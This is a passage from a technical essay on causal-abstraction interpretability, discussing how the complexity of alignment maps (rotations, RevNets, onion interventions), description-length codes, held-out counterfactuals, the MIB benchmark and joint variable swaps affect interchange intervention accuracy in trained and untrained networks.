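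But the labels record whether a swap produced the right answer to the same question. Each average consists of states chosen because they succeeded or failed in an almost identical intervention, so part of the gap between 80% and 9% follows from the selection. The experiment has no trained map, but the behaviour under test still determines which states it uses. Mehrafarin and Konstas also averaged their best directions over all the questions in a task, which removes most of what is specific to one question. LLaMA's accuracy fell back to 46%, even on the questions that had supplied the directions.

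## Limits on the map's size and description length

A map can learn the task itself only if it has enough capacity, so a researcher can try to prevent this by making the map smaller. But a map that is too small will also miss variables that the network uses in a complicated form. It is hard to choose a limit between these extremes, or to find a measure that accounts for the map's complexity.

### What a researcher can limit

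The simplest way to limit the map is to restrict its class, for example to rotations. With RevNets, a researcher can also limit the depth (number of layers) and the width (number of neurons in the small networks inside each layer). The intervention size limits how much of the state a swap replaces, and the number of training pairs limits how much the map can learn about the task.

Training time also limits what a map can fit. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a RevNet to the untrained 31M Pythia model, the loss was flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then fell suddenly. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have recorded a poor fit and might have concluded that the map was too weak to make random weights appear to implement the algorithm. For the two smallest models, the maps converged only with higher numerical precision and a higher learning rate. A low score on an untrained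 network may therefore reflect poor optimisation, so a fair comparison gives the map the same generous training budget on the trained and untrained networks.

### The freedom in a linear swap

Suppose a researcher uses a rotation to swap k directions of a hidden state with d coordinates. For d = 4,096, the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. Its rows must have length one and be at right angles to one another, which leaves 8,386,560 free numbers. Most of these make no difference to the swap, because turning the swapped coordinates among themselves has no effect, and neither does turning the unswapped ones. All that matters is which k-dimensional subspace the researcher swaps, and specifying it takes

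k(d − k)

numbers. That is 4,095 for one direction and 258,048 for 64. A general invertible linear map has twice as much freedom, because it can read along one set of directions and write along another.

The formula k(d − k) gives zero when k = d, since swapping the whole state leaves no directions to choose. A larger intervention therefore doesn't always allow more freedom in choosing directions. Swapping 4,000 of the 4,096 directions replaces nearly the whole state but involves 384,000 free numbers, less than a tenth of the figure for 2,048 directions. The larger swap can still carry more information from the source, which k(d − k) doesn't measure.

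An invertible network has a different kind of freedom. A standard RevNet layer splits the state into halves a and b and computes

a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. The layer is easy to invert even if F and G are not, because subtracting G(a′) from b′ recovers b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ then recovers a. Suppose F and G each have one hidden layer of 64 neurons. The table compares the free numbers in a linear swap with the weights of such a RevNet, ignoring the few extra constants in each layer.

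| Map | d = 1,024 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 direction | 1,023 | 4,095 |
| Linear, 64 directions | 61,440 | 258,048 |
| Linear, half of all directions | 262,144 | 4,194,304 |
| RevNet, 1 layer | 131,072 | 524,288 |
| RevNet, 8 layers | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

At d = 4,096, the eight-layer RevNet has exactly as many weights as the largest linear swap has free parameters. They are equally complex by this count, but the RevNet can compute functions that no linear swap can.

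### Why parameter counts mislead

A parameter count measures how many numbers training can adjust, but not what those adjustments can do. In principle, a single number can memorise any list of yes-or-no labels if its nth binary digit stores the label of the nth input pair. Real parameters have limited precision, so this only works for short lists, but it shows that capacity depends on how a map uses its parameters. Conversely, the 4,095 free numbers in a one-direction swap can only change the direction the swap moves along. They can't make the size of the move depend on, say, whether two objects match, unless that information already lies along that direction.

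The network also supplies some of the capacity. A linear swap in an early layer feeds into many non-linear layers, and a very wide random layer already contains rough versions of many functions. A map with the same number of free parameters can therefore fit more in one network than in another.

A more direct approach is to measure how many labels a map can memorise. Sutter and colleagues came close to this when they investigated why RevNets couldn't fit the algorithm that stores the first object in the hierarchical equality task. IIA on the training data didn't exceed 0.55 with the usual 1.28 million training pairs, but it exceeded 0.99 with only 1,000. The RevNet could apparently memorise 1,000 answers but could neither memorise 1.28 million nor learn a rule that produced them.

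Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same hidden state, so the network had not discarded the first object. But states whose inputs agreed on both equalities had moved very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such states was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 between states whose inputs differed on at least one equality. The corresponding distances between the inputs themselves were 0.085 and 0.16. The first object's identity is therefore preserved in tiny differences between states that a RevNet of limited capacity will have difficulty separating.

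With too few training pairs, the map can memorise the answers, so a high training score means little. A very large number of pairs rules out memorisation but gives the map more opportunity to learn the algorithm's rule.

### How the score changes with the map's complexity

A researcher can vary the limit instead of fixing it, and measure how the score changes. Sutter and colleagues first did this in the trained equality network, using a one-layer RevNet and the algorithm with both equalities. Mean IIA over five seeds rose with the RevNet's width and the intervention size. They found similar patterns in the other layers and for the algorithm that stores only the left equality.

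They then repeated the comparison at different stages of the network's training. The most complex map scored well from the start, while simpler maps improved gradually. For the algorithm that stores the first object, some alignment appeared during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, and then faded. A trained network can score lower than a partly trained one because it has compressed information the algorithm requires.

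The limit can also change which of two algorithms appears better. In another task, the input is three pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm, And-Or, stores those two facts and checks that both are true. The other, And-Or-And, stores whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then checks that at least one is true. Without interventions, the two algorithms always give the same answer.

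With linear maps, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And, particularly in the later layers, where And-Or-And fell towards 0.5. With RevNets, And-Or-And reached near-perfect IIA at a width of only 4, while And-Or did not reach a perfect score in the second layer at any width in that sweep. Ten-layer RevNets fitted both algorithms almost perfectly. A researcher could therefore prefer either algorithm, or neither, depending on the map. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may store And-Or-And's variables in a simple form at first and in a non-linear form later.

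The clearest trend was in the 410M Pythia model on the IOI task, where the map complexity needed for near-perfect IIA fell as the model learned the task. Eight-layer RevNets fitted the algorithm at every checkpoint. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model.

This is better evidence than a high score from the eight-layer map, because the trained and untrained models now differ. We would expect this difference if training had organised the hidden state around the variable. But training also makes other information easier to use, including which name the model is about to predict, and a small map could use that instead. Comparing rival algorithms would help distinguish these explanations. If the required complexity fell just as far for an algorithm that the model doesn't run, the trend would reflect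 a general change in the hidden states rather than the particular variable.

The one-layer result also shows the problem with parameter counts. Sutter and colleagues used a width of 64 and swapped half of the model's 1,024 coordinates. The one-layer map scored higher than the linear swap, although it had half as many parameters if the RevNet layers had the form assumed in the table.

### Accuracy against complexity

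Research on probes offers a way to compare whole curves. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) evaluates probes on accuracy and complexity together. Let A(p) be the accuracy of a probe p and C(p) its complexity. The probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe p′ in the same family has both

A(p′) > A(p) and C(p′) < C(p).

The Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier, which gives the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. A representation is better for a task if its frontier is higher. The area under the frontier summarises it in one number, called the Pareto hypervolume. If A*(c) is the best accuracy with complexity at most c, the area is

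∫ A*(c) dc, from 0 to C_max.

Without the upper limit C_max, the area would be infinite.

For alignment maps, IIA would measure accuracy, and the number of RevNet layers could measure complexity. The Pythia sweep is already a rough version of this frontier. The frontiers for the trained and untrained models meet when the map has eight layers and separate when it has one or two, so comparing only the most complex maps would hide the difference.

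However, the area under the frontier depends on the choice of C_max. Suppose a trained network reaches 100% IIA with one layer, while an untrained one stays at 50% until the map has four layers and then jumps to 100%. Averaged over depths from one to eight, IIA is 100% for the trained network and 79% for the untrained one. Extending the range to 32 layers raises the untrained average to 95% and shrinks the gap from 21 points to 5, even though neither network has changed. Measuring complexity in weights instead of layers, or on a logarithmic scale, would change the gap again. The frontier itself is therefore more informative than the area under it.

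### Charging for the map in bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, and it is shorter when the relation between the two is simple. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applies this measure to probes. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the description length must also account for it.

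In an online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. She sends the first block of labels without a model, and both of them train the same probe on that block. The probe's predictions then shorten the message for the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

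L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1. Here θᵢ are the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that needs many examples will predict the early blocks badly, and the message will be long even if its final accuracy is excellent.

The alternative is a variational code, which charges for the weights explicitly:

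L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)]

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The description length is the number of bits needed to describe the change from α to β, plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels given weights drawn from β. Weights that don't need to be precise take few bits to describe.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the control task from the previous section, in which each word has a random part-of-speech tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Each cell below gives the result for the real tags first and the random tags second.

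| ELMo representation | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

For the word embeddings, accuracy was higher on the random tags, but sending them took more bits. The variational method also removed unnecessary neurons during training. The probe for the first layer kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. The description lengths were stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy for the word embeddings was misleading in eight of them.

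Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random matrices in place of the weights above them. This version was therefore not completely untrained. On a second part-of-speech dataset, first-layer probes reached 97.8% accuracy with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, with online code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. The difference in code length was smaller for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, at 51 kilobits with trained weights and 65 with random ones.

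The variational and online codes agreed closely in these experiments, but they may not elsewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Blier and Ollivier, who found that variational codes often greatly overestimate description length, and that online codes are tighter and follow generalisation more closely. The online code is also easier to apply to alignment maps, because it uses ordinary training on growing sets of data.

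### An online code for counterfactual labels

In the adapted code, Alice and Bob both have the network and every pair of base and source inputs, and Alice sends Bob the counterfactual labels. The predictor is now the frozen network with a swap under the fitted map, so a label y* takes −log₂ p(y* | h′) bits to send. The network adds nothing to the message length because both already have it. The message gets longer when it takes many examples to fit a map that makes the network produce the right labels.

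In 2025, Sutter and colleagues listed this kind of code among the probing literature's responses to overly powerful probes. They identified control tasks as the only one of those responses already in use for causal abstraction. The following numbers are therefore invented for illustration. The task has two possible labels, so encoding a label without a model takes one bit.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, trained network | Total | Bits per label, untrained network | Total |
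|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.10 | 110 |
| 201–400 | 0.30 | 60 | 1.05 | 210 |
| 401–800 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.90 | 360 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.08 | 64 | 0.40 | 320 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 0.06 | 96 | 0.10 | 160 |
| All | | 440 | | 1,260 |

A code length of 0.10 bits per label corresponds to a typical probability of 93% for the right label, and 0.06 bits to 96%. By the last block, both maps could have nearly the same IIA. Their total code lengths still differ because the untrained network's map needed several hundred more examples before its predictions became useful. Early on, its labels took more than one bit each to encode, because a map that has memorised a few examples assigns high probability to wrong labels on new ones.

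The difference of 820 bits is more informative than the ratio between the two totals. If Alice sent another million labels at the final rates, the totals would become about 60,000 and 101,000 bits, and most of the gap would come from small differences in final confidence, not from how hard the map was to learn. If both maps eventually became perfect, the ratio would depend mainly on the number of labels. Random part-of-speech tags don't have quite this problem, because each new word adds something to memorise, whereas counterfactual labels follow one fixed rule.

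A deeper limitation is that description length measures how readily a particular class of maps can use the network, and the researcher has to choose that class. Bob could calculate every counterfactual label himself if Alice sent him the high-level algorithm, which would take very few bits. The code is long only because the rule is hard to learn with the agreed class of maps and training procedure. If the maps had a built-in operation for comparing two objects, even an untrained equality network might give a short code.

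### A constrained non-linear map

A good limit on complexity should allow a non-linear variable when the network has one. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) provide a test case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single hidden state, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. Networks with 64 neurons repeated 97% of new sequences exactly.

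The obvious algorithm has one variable for each position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues searched for these variables with a form of DAS that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. The search worked in large networks but failed completely in small ones. Variables for pairs of neighbouring symbols also failed in the small networks.

They then looked at the gates, which control how much each new symbol changes the hidden state. In the small network, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence progressed. This suggested that the network stored every symbol in the same directions but at decreasing sizes. For example, it could store the sequence (c, a, b) as

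c + 0.4a + 0.16b

where each letter stands for that symbol's vector. The output layer detects the largest component, c. The network then receives c as its next input, subtracts it, and finds a. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network reaches each symbol by peeling off the one before it. A linear swap can't isolate the second position, since every direction it might swap also carries part of the other symbols.

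To change the second symbol from a to d, one adds 0.4(d − a). The general intervention at position j is

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

s_j = gγʲ + βj + b

where E holds one learned vector for each symbol, and ⊙ multiplies neuron by neuron. The scaling rule has four learned numbers for each neuron (g, γ, β and b). The table gives the share of interventions that succeeded.

| Intervention | 64 neurons | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
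|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

At 64 neurons, the onion intervention has 2,176 parameters, 1,920 for the symbols and 256 for the scaling. A rotation of 64 coordinates has 2,016 free parameters, so the parameter count explains little of the large difference in success. The onion intervention is limited by its form, because it must use the same 30 vectors at all nine positions and follow one simple scaling rule. A separate vector for every symbol and position would require 17,280 parameters. Fixing γ and β at 1, which removes most of the rule's ability to adapt to position, reduced success to 21%.

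The intervention also has no access to the rest of the sequence. It adds the same vector every time for a given position, old symbol and new symbol, and the network must still repeat the other symbols. An untrained network couldn't do that, so the map cannot perform the task for the network. A RevNet is much less restricted because the change it makes can depend on the whole hidden state.

Csordás and colleagues checked that the linear method could work in such a small network by training another 64-neuron GRU. This one did not receive its previous outputs while repeating the sequence, so it could not peel off symbols in the same way. Linear swaps of symbol pairs succeeded in 95% of cases in this network, and onion interventions in 41%. Each method worked well on the representation in one of the two networks and much less well on the other.

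The contrast nearly disappears in larger networks. With 1,024 neurons, linear swaps worked perfectly, but onion interventions also succeeded 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of scaling rates across many neurons can imitate gates that close one after another. The onion intervention also has 34 parameters per neuron, so it becomes more flexible as the network grows. Even a tightly constrained map can therefore fit a network that has a simpler linear description.

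Greater general capacity did not make up for the wrong form. At 64 neurons, a non-linear probe that tried to decode the whole sequence at once succeeded in 4% of cases, while a probe that peeled off one symbol at a time succeeded in 97%. The successful map came from a hypothesis about the mechanism, and it's unclear how often language models will require such hypotheses. Onion representations suit sequences that a network reads back in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues found that only small networks relied on them. They think similar representations could occur in transformers but did not test this.

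### Whether rotations are a reasonable default

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers who allow non-linear maps have no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. The debate over probes produced several methods but no agreement on the right one. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant variables are linear, and otherwise studying the trade-off. They lean towards the linear view because their linear scores tracked Pythia's accuracy, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

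The difficulties above support their conclusion if "principled" means independent of any assumption about how networks store information. Counting parameters makes a rotation and a RevNet look comparable when they aren't, and areas and code lengths depend on choices about scale or training. No single ranking of maps by complexity will suit every network. For example, the onion representation is simple in a class of maps that includes position-dependent scaling, but rotations can't express it.

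Rotations are still a more justified default than an arbitrary RevNet. Neural network layers usually compute weighted sums of their inputs, so later layers can use a variable directly if it lies along a direction. A variable that only an eight-layer map can extract may require more computation than the network's remaining layers can perform.

The third layer of the equality network is an extreme case. As Sutter and colleagues define the network, only one more matrix multiplication follows, before the scores become probabilities. After a linear swap, the score for "true" minus the score for "false" is therefore a sum of two parts, one from the source and one from the base. Take one input where both pairs match and another where neither does. Both should give "true", but swapping left equality in either direction should give "false". Write f₁ and f₂ for what the swapped parts of the two inputs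 contribute to the score difference, and g₁ and g₂ for the contributions of everything else. Perfect IIA, together with correct ordinary answers, would require

f₁ + g₁ > 0 and f₂ + g₂ > 0, but f₂ + g₁ < 0 and f₁ + g₂ < 0.

The first two inequalities make f₁ + f₂ + g₁ + g₂ positive, and the last two make it negative, so no linear map can satisfy all four. The network must have already compared the two equalities by the third layer, because nothing after that layer could compare them. When a RevNet achieves near-perfect IIA at that layer, it must make the comparison after the swap and write the new answer into the state. In this case, the failure of linear maps is a correct warning, even though the state may still contain information about left equality.

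The same argument is weaker in the middle of a language model. A dozen non-linear layers follow the location that Sutter and colleagues used in the 410M Pythia model, and together they might use a variable that no single direction contains. Rotations can also give misleading scores, either by overstating an effect or by exploiting a very wide random layer. Restricting the map to rotations makes fitting harder, but it is not evidence that the network stores its variables linearly.

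A rotation is therefore a sensible place to start a complexity sweep. If it scores well on the trained network and near chance on untrained ones, a RevNet's higher score adds little. If only a RevNet succeeds, the useful comparison is with untrained networks and rival algorithms, using the smallest RevNet that works. If these also score highly, a larger RevNet can't resolve the ambiguity. With a specific hypothesis about the variable's form, like the one Csordás and colleagues drew from the gates, the researcher can test a narrower map.

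## New counterfactuals and combined interventions

Limiting a map's complexity makes it harder for the map to learn the task. A researcher can also leave the map unchanged and test it on cases its training labels did not cover. The meaning of a good score then depends on what the researcher held out.

### What a test can withhold

The table runs roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Withheld from training | Indirect object identification (IOI) | Hierarchical equality |
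|---|---|---|
| Pairs | New sentences with familiar names and wording | New objects from the same range |
| Values | Names that appear in no training sentence | Objects from a part of the range that training skipped |
| Templates | A new wording of the story | Not available, because the input has a fixed format |
| Tasks | Name the giver instead of the receiver | A second question that also depends on left equality |
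| Combinations | Take the order of the names from one source and the names themselves from another | Take left equality from one source and right equality from another |

Most studies test maps on fresh pairs of inputs. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues scored each map on 10,000 interventions not used to train it. The objects are lists of random numbers, so almost every test pair contains objects that were not in the training data. A flexible map can still pass this test on a network that has learned nothing, since the score of more than 80% on the untrained equality network came from fresh pairs.

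It can also pass with an algorithm that nobody trained into the network. Sutter and colleagues returned to the task with three pairs of objects and its two rival algorithms, And-Or and And-Or-And. They used interchange intervention training to put And-Or-And's variables in the second layer of one network and And-Or's in the second layer of another. With linear maps, And-Or-And fitted the first network almost perfectly, while And-Or reached about 0.75. In the second network, And-Or fitted almost perfectly and And-Or-And reached about 0.65. With RevNets, the difference between the trained algorithm and its rival almost disappeared in both networks.

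Planting one set of variables doesn't prove that the other set is absent, but the planted values don't determine the other set's values. For example, when And-Or-And's two variables are both false, the middle pair may or may not match, so the RevNet must get that information from elsewhere in the hidden state. Success on fresh pairs rules out memorised examples but little else.

### Names the map has never seen

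In the main IOI experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues then ran a version with no shared names. They used the 410M Pythia model and swapped half of the hidden state's coordinates at layer 12, as before. They fitted linear maps and RevNets of width 64 on both the untrained and the fully trained model.

On the untrained model, even complex maps did not yield a working alignment. On the trained model, the RevNet still reached perfect IIA on the unseen names, and the linear map's IIA on the same test was "reasonably high". According to the paper's general discussion, the learned map fails to generalise when the names are disjoint, but the detailed results show this failure only for the untrained model.

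This is the clearest separation so far between a trained and an untrained network under a flexible map. With shared names, the RevNet scored near 100% on both networks.

The difference arises because the map fakes the task on random weights by learning one hidden state for each name. It has no state for an unseen name and has no way to derive one, since Pythia uses separate vectors to read tokens and to score them at the output, and both sets are random before training. A larger map would not help, because neither the way the network reads "Kristi" nor the states learned for other names indicate which state would make it write "Kristi".

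Training teaches a model to carry names from the context to the output, because continuing ordinary text requires it. A map can use this ability for names that were not in the map's own training data. The disjoint-names test therefore shows whether a network can copy a name, but it is weaker evidence about the order of the names, which is the variable in the algorithm. If a trained model could copy names but chose between them at random, a RevNet could still pass the test by computing the order itself and using the model only to copy the name.

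The trained 31M and 70M Pythia models may be close to this description, but the published test covers only the 410M model.

Unseen values are less of an obstacle in the equality task because similar objects produce similar hidden states, so a continuous map can interpolate between the values it was trained on. A stricter test would train the map only on objects from one part of the range, such as those whose first number is negative, and test it on the rest.

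### New wording and new answers

A new template changes the words around the variable but not its role. Wu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Alpaca, which judged whether an amount lay between two prices. They kept the rotation that Boundless DAS had found and changed the prompt, for instance by using other prices. They reported that the alignment was robust to changes in the inputs and instructions.

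The rotation fitted to an untrained model failed the same checks, but it had barely beaten a constant answer even on its own training format. It therefore had almost nothing to transfer, which makes the contrast with Alpaca less impressive.

Success on a new template doesn't show that a swap measures the network's own effect, because the exaggeration Tanyel and Ayvaz found in DAS carried over to held-out IOI templates.

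### What a swap should leave alone

A swap can also fail by changing too much. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests for this with facts about entities such as cities. Suppose the base is about Lima, the source is about Cairo, and the researcher swaps only the continent. The model should now answer "Africa" when asked for Lima's continent, but still answer "Spanish" when asked which language people speak in Lima.

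The cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as predicted. The isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The extreme cases are easy to work out for a model that knows all the facts and two cities that differ in both attributes.

| Intervention | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Swap everything about the city | 100% | 0% | 50% |
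| Swap only the continent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An intervention that isolates nothing could do well on either score alone. Questions about language are also new counterfactuals for a map trained only on questions about continents. If the map is trained on both, as in the multi-task version of DAS that Huang and colleagues developed, the language questions are no longer new, and isolation is part of the training objective. To test isolation, a researcher would then have to keep some attribute, such as the time zone, out of training.

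*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) tests a method closely related to DAS on RAVEL. Like DAS, the method swaps a linear subspace, but its training labels come from the network's own answers instead of from an algorithm. It scored below DAS for every model and attribute they measured, and above the other published methods in all but one comparison. Muratore and Mathis attribute the gap with DAS to the models' probabilities, which made poor labels because they were spread thinly over the possible answers.

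### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardises the data on which researchers compare methods. Each task has a training set for fitting, a validation set for tuning and two test sets, one public and one private. Researchers submit their fitted maps to a server that scores them on the private set, so nobody can use that set to choose the layer, the intervention size or the best of ten runs.

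The private IOI set also contains names and objects that appear in neither the training set nor the public test set. A map that learned a separate state for each name would do badly on it. For arithmetic, the benchmark puts every pair of numbers into six sentence templates. The varied wording discourages a map from relying on one phrasing, but it tests transfer only if a template is held out of training.

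MIB also designs its counterfactuals so that different variables predict different answers. In one task, the prompt says that a box is brown, asks for its colour and lists four lettered options:

- A: gray
- B: black
- C: white
- D: brown

Suppose the options in the base question are labeled A to D and the correct answer is D. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option (fourth), then looks up the letter at that position. In the source question, the options are labeled K, M, Q and T, and the correct answer is the second, M. Replacing the base's position variable with the source's should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base. Replacing the answer letter instead should make it answer M. If the source also used the letters A to D, both swaps would be expected to produce B, and the test could not distinguish the two variables.

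The table shows IIA in percent for Gemma-2-2B on these colour questions and on school science questions in the same four-option format. Each cell gives the average over layers, then the best layer in brackets. Sparse autoencoders re-express a hidden state as many features, few of which are active at once. Muratore and Mathis added the random directions as a baseline.

| Method | Colour, position | Colour, letter | Science, position | Science, letter |
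|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 76 (88) | 88 (94) |
| Chosen neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 63 (80) | 82 (99) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 54 (70) | 70 (89) |
| Whole-state swap | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 43 (74) | 63 (100) |
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 19 (28) | 33 (33) | 18 (27) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best and that sparse autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons. For the answer letter, however, a whole-state swap reaches 100% in the best layer, and DAS can't improve on that. The counterfactual label here is the source's own answer, so the swap has nothing to preserve from the base. The position is a harder test, because the model must combine the source's position with the base's letters. DAS beats the whole-state swap by 16 points on the colour questions and 14 on the science questions, even in the best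 layer. (Scores for the carry in two-digit addition were much lower for every method.)

The colour task has only 260 questions. Muratore and Mathis note that one test pair is worth 0.8 points, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

MIB includes only trained models, so its rankings don't show how much of each score the same method would get on a model with random weights. It also proposes the same algorithm for the colour and science questions, so a researcher could fit the position swap on the colour questions and apply it unchanged to the science questions. If the swap still worked, the model would probably be using one position variable for both.

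Muratore and Mathis tried something close to this by changing the labels on the options. They fitted linear swaps for the position at layer 17 of Gemma, then froze them. With lowercase letters in both base and source, every learned swap succeeded in 100% of cases. With digits in the source and the original letters in the base, the swaps succeeded in between 92.4% and 95.8% of cases. With digits in the base, the success rate fell to between 45.3% and 49.3%.

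The model itself answered 95.0% of the digit-labelled questions correctly, so the drop does not come from failing the task. Muratore and Mathis conclude that these coordinates encode the position independently of the source's labels. When the base uses digits, though, the model doesn't rely on those coordinates alone. DAS showed the same asymmetry as their method. A transfer test should report changes to the base and changes to the source separately, because an overall average would have hidden this asymmetry.

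### Carries that did not transfer

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used an unusually strict held-out test in its search for the carry digit mentioned at the start. The model was Olmo-3-7B at different stages of post-training. The two problems in each test pair had opposite carries into one column, and flipping this carry should change only one digit of the answer.

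Suppose the base is 2341 + 1425 = 3766 and the source is 2347 + 1425 = 3772. Only the source carries a 1 into the tens column. Giving the base the source's carry should produce 3776, which is the answer to neither problem. Pushing the model towards the source's answer would not produce 3776, and neither would a swap that also changed the units digit.

Boundless DAS produced the whole predicted answer for one of the 64 held-out pairs in one version of the model and for eight in the other. It often failed to preserve the other digits. The study also replaced all the activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the relevant column, without training anything, and this failed on all 64 pairs tested. Linear probes could still read the carry from the model's activations.

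The study does not conclude from the low held-out score that the model lacks a carry variable. The swap may have been in the wrong place, the training may have gone badly, the encoding may be non-linear or widely distributed, or the model may add numbers without the carry that schoolchildren learn. Interpreting a held-out score this low also requires the training score, which shows whether the map fitted its training pairs but failed to transfer, or never fitted them at all. If it never fitted them, testing it on more varied problems would add no new information.

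### Swapping two variables at once

An algorithm with two variables also predicts what happens when both change. To test this, a researcher fits one swap for each variable separately, then applies both to the same base with values from different sources. Write swap_L(h, s) for the hidden state that results from putting the left equality of source s into state h, and swap_R for the same operation on right equality. With a base b and sources s₁ and s₂, the two possible orders are

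swap_R(swap_L(b, s₁), s₂)

swap_L(swap_R(b, s₂), s₁)

Applying two interventions to different variables should give the algorithm's answer in either order. In a causal model, the order in which two different variables are set doesn't change the result, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger et al.) makes this one of the laws that interventions must obey.

Suppose the base is (a, a, b, c), where left equality is true and right equality is false. The source for left equality, (d, e, f, f), supplies "false", and the source for right equality, (g, h, i, i), supplies "true". The last two columns compare two imaginary networks. One stores both equalities and compares them in a later layer. The other stores only the final answer and a record of the four objects, and its output copies the stored answer.

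| Swap | Left, right in the algorithm | Label | Network with both equalities | Network with only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true, false | false | false | false |
| Left only | false, false | true | true | true |
| Right only | true, true | true | true | true |
| Left, then right | false, true | false | false | true |
| Right, then left | false, true | false | false | true |

Each swap alone changes the answer to "true", and the two together should change it back. An intervention that just pushes the output towards "true" will therefore fail when both are made.

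In the second network, the fitted maps do all the comparing. The left map uses the stored third and fourth objects to convert the stored answer into the value of left equality that would produce it. This is an invertible change of coordinates. Swapping that value always puts the correct new answer into the state, so IIA for left equality is 100%. The right map does the same for right equality, using the first two objects, and its IIA is also 100%.

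The swaps fail together because neither one updates the record. When the right swap follows the left one, it looks up the first two objects and calculates the answer from their match in the base, which erases the effect of the left swap. The result is correct only when the first source has the same left equality as the base. If this happens half the time, two swaps that each score perfectly alone have a joint IIA of 50%, which is chance.

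Geiger and colleagues note a similar requirement in their circuit for the equality task. After an intervention changes right equality, a later swap of left equality must use the changed value rather than recompute it from the inputs.

The order of the swaps matters only if the researcher fitted a separate map for each variable. If a single map gives each variable its own block of coordinates, writing to one block leaves the other unchanged, so both orders produce the same state. This holds for every invertible map, including a RevNet fitted to random weights. Researchers therefore learn nothing from agreement between the two orders, but they can learn from the accuracy of the joint swap, since it may still give the wrong output.

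With separately fitted rotations, the geometry shows what can go wrong. Suppose left equality lies along a direction u and right equality along v, both of length one. Write α = u·(s₁ − b) and β = v·(s₂ − b) for the changes that the two swaps would make alone. Swapping left first and right second gives a state that differs from the opposite order by

(u·v)(βu − αv)

The second swap leaves the first variable unchanged when the directions u and v are at right angles. If u·v = 0.6 and both changes equal 1, the second swap hits its target exactly but moves the first variable from 1 to 1.24. Whether the output changes depends on how sensitive the later layers are to this error.

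Small errors also add up even when the variables don't conflict. In the equality task, one failed swap gives the wrong answer, but two failures cancel and give the right one. If each swap works 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the joint IIA should be 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A score of 82% would then be no reason to doubt the algorithm, but a score of 50% would be.

The original DAS experiments on the equality task trained on swaps of single variables and of both together. Sutter and colleagues did the same. For the algorithm with both equalities, a third of the interventions changed the left one, a third the right one, and a third both. They used the same proportions for And-Or and And-Or-And. Their high scores therefore include joint swaps, but the map had been trained on swaps of that kind. MIB's accuracy measure changes one variable at a time, as do the tests by Muratore and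 Mathis. Joint swaps are impossible in the IOI algorithm that Sutter and colleagues used, because it has only one variable.

None of these experiments trained only on single swaps and then tested on joint ones. For the equality task, this would only require removing the joint swaps, a third of the training set. The test would be most useful for RevNets on untrained networks, where a high score would show that a flexible map can also produce composition by itself. This is possible in principle, since the circuit described earlier, in which nothing reads the stored left equality, passes every joint swap under the right translation.

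### What generalisation earns

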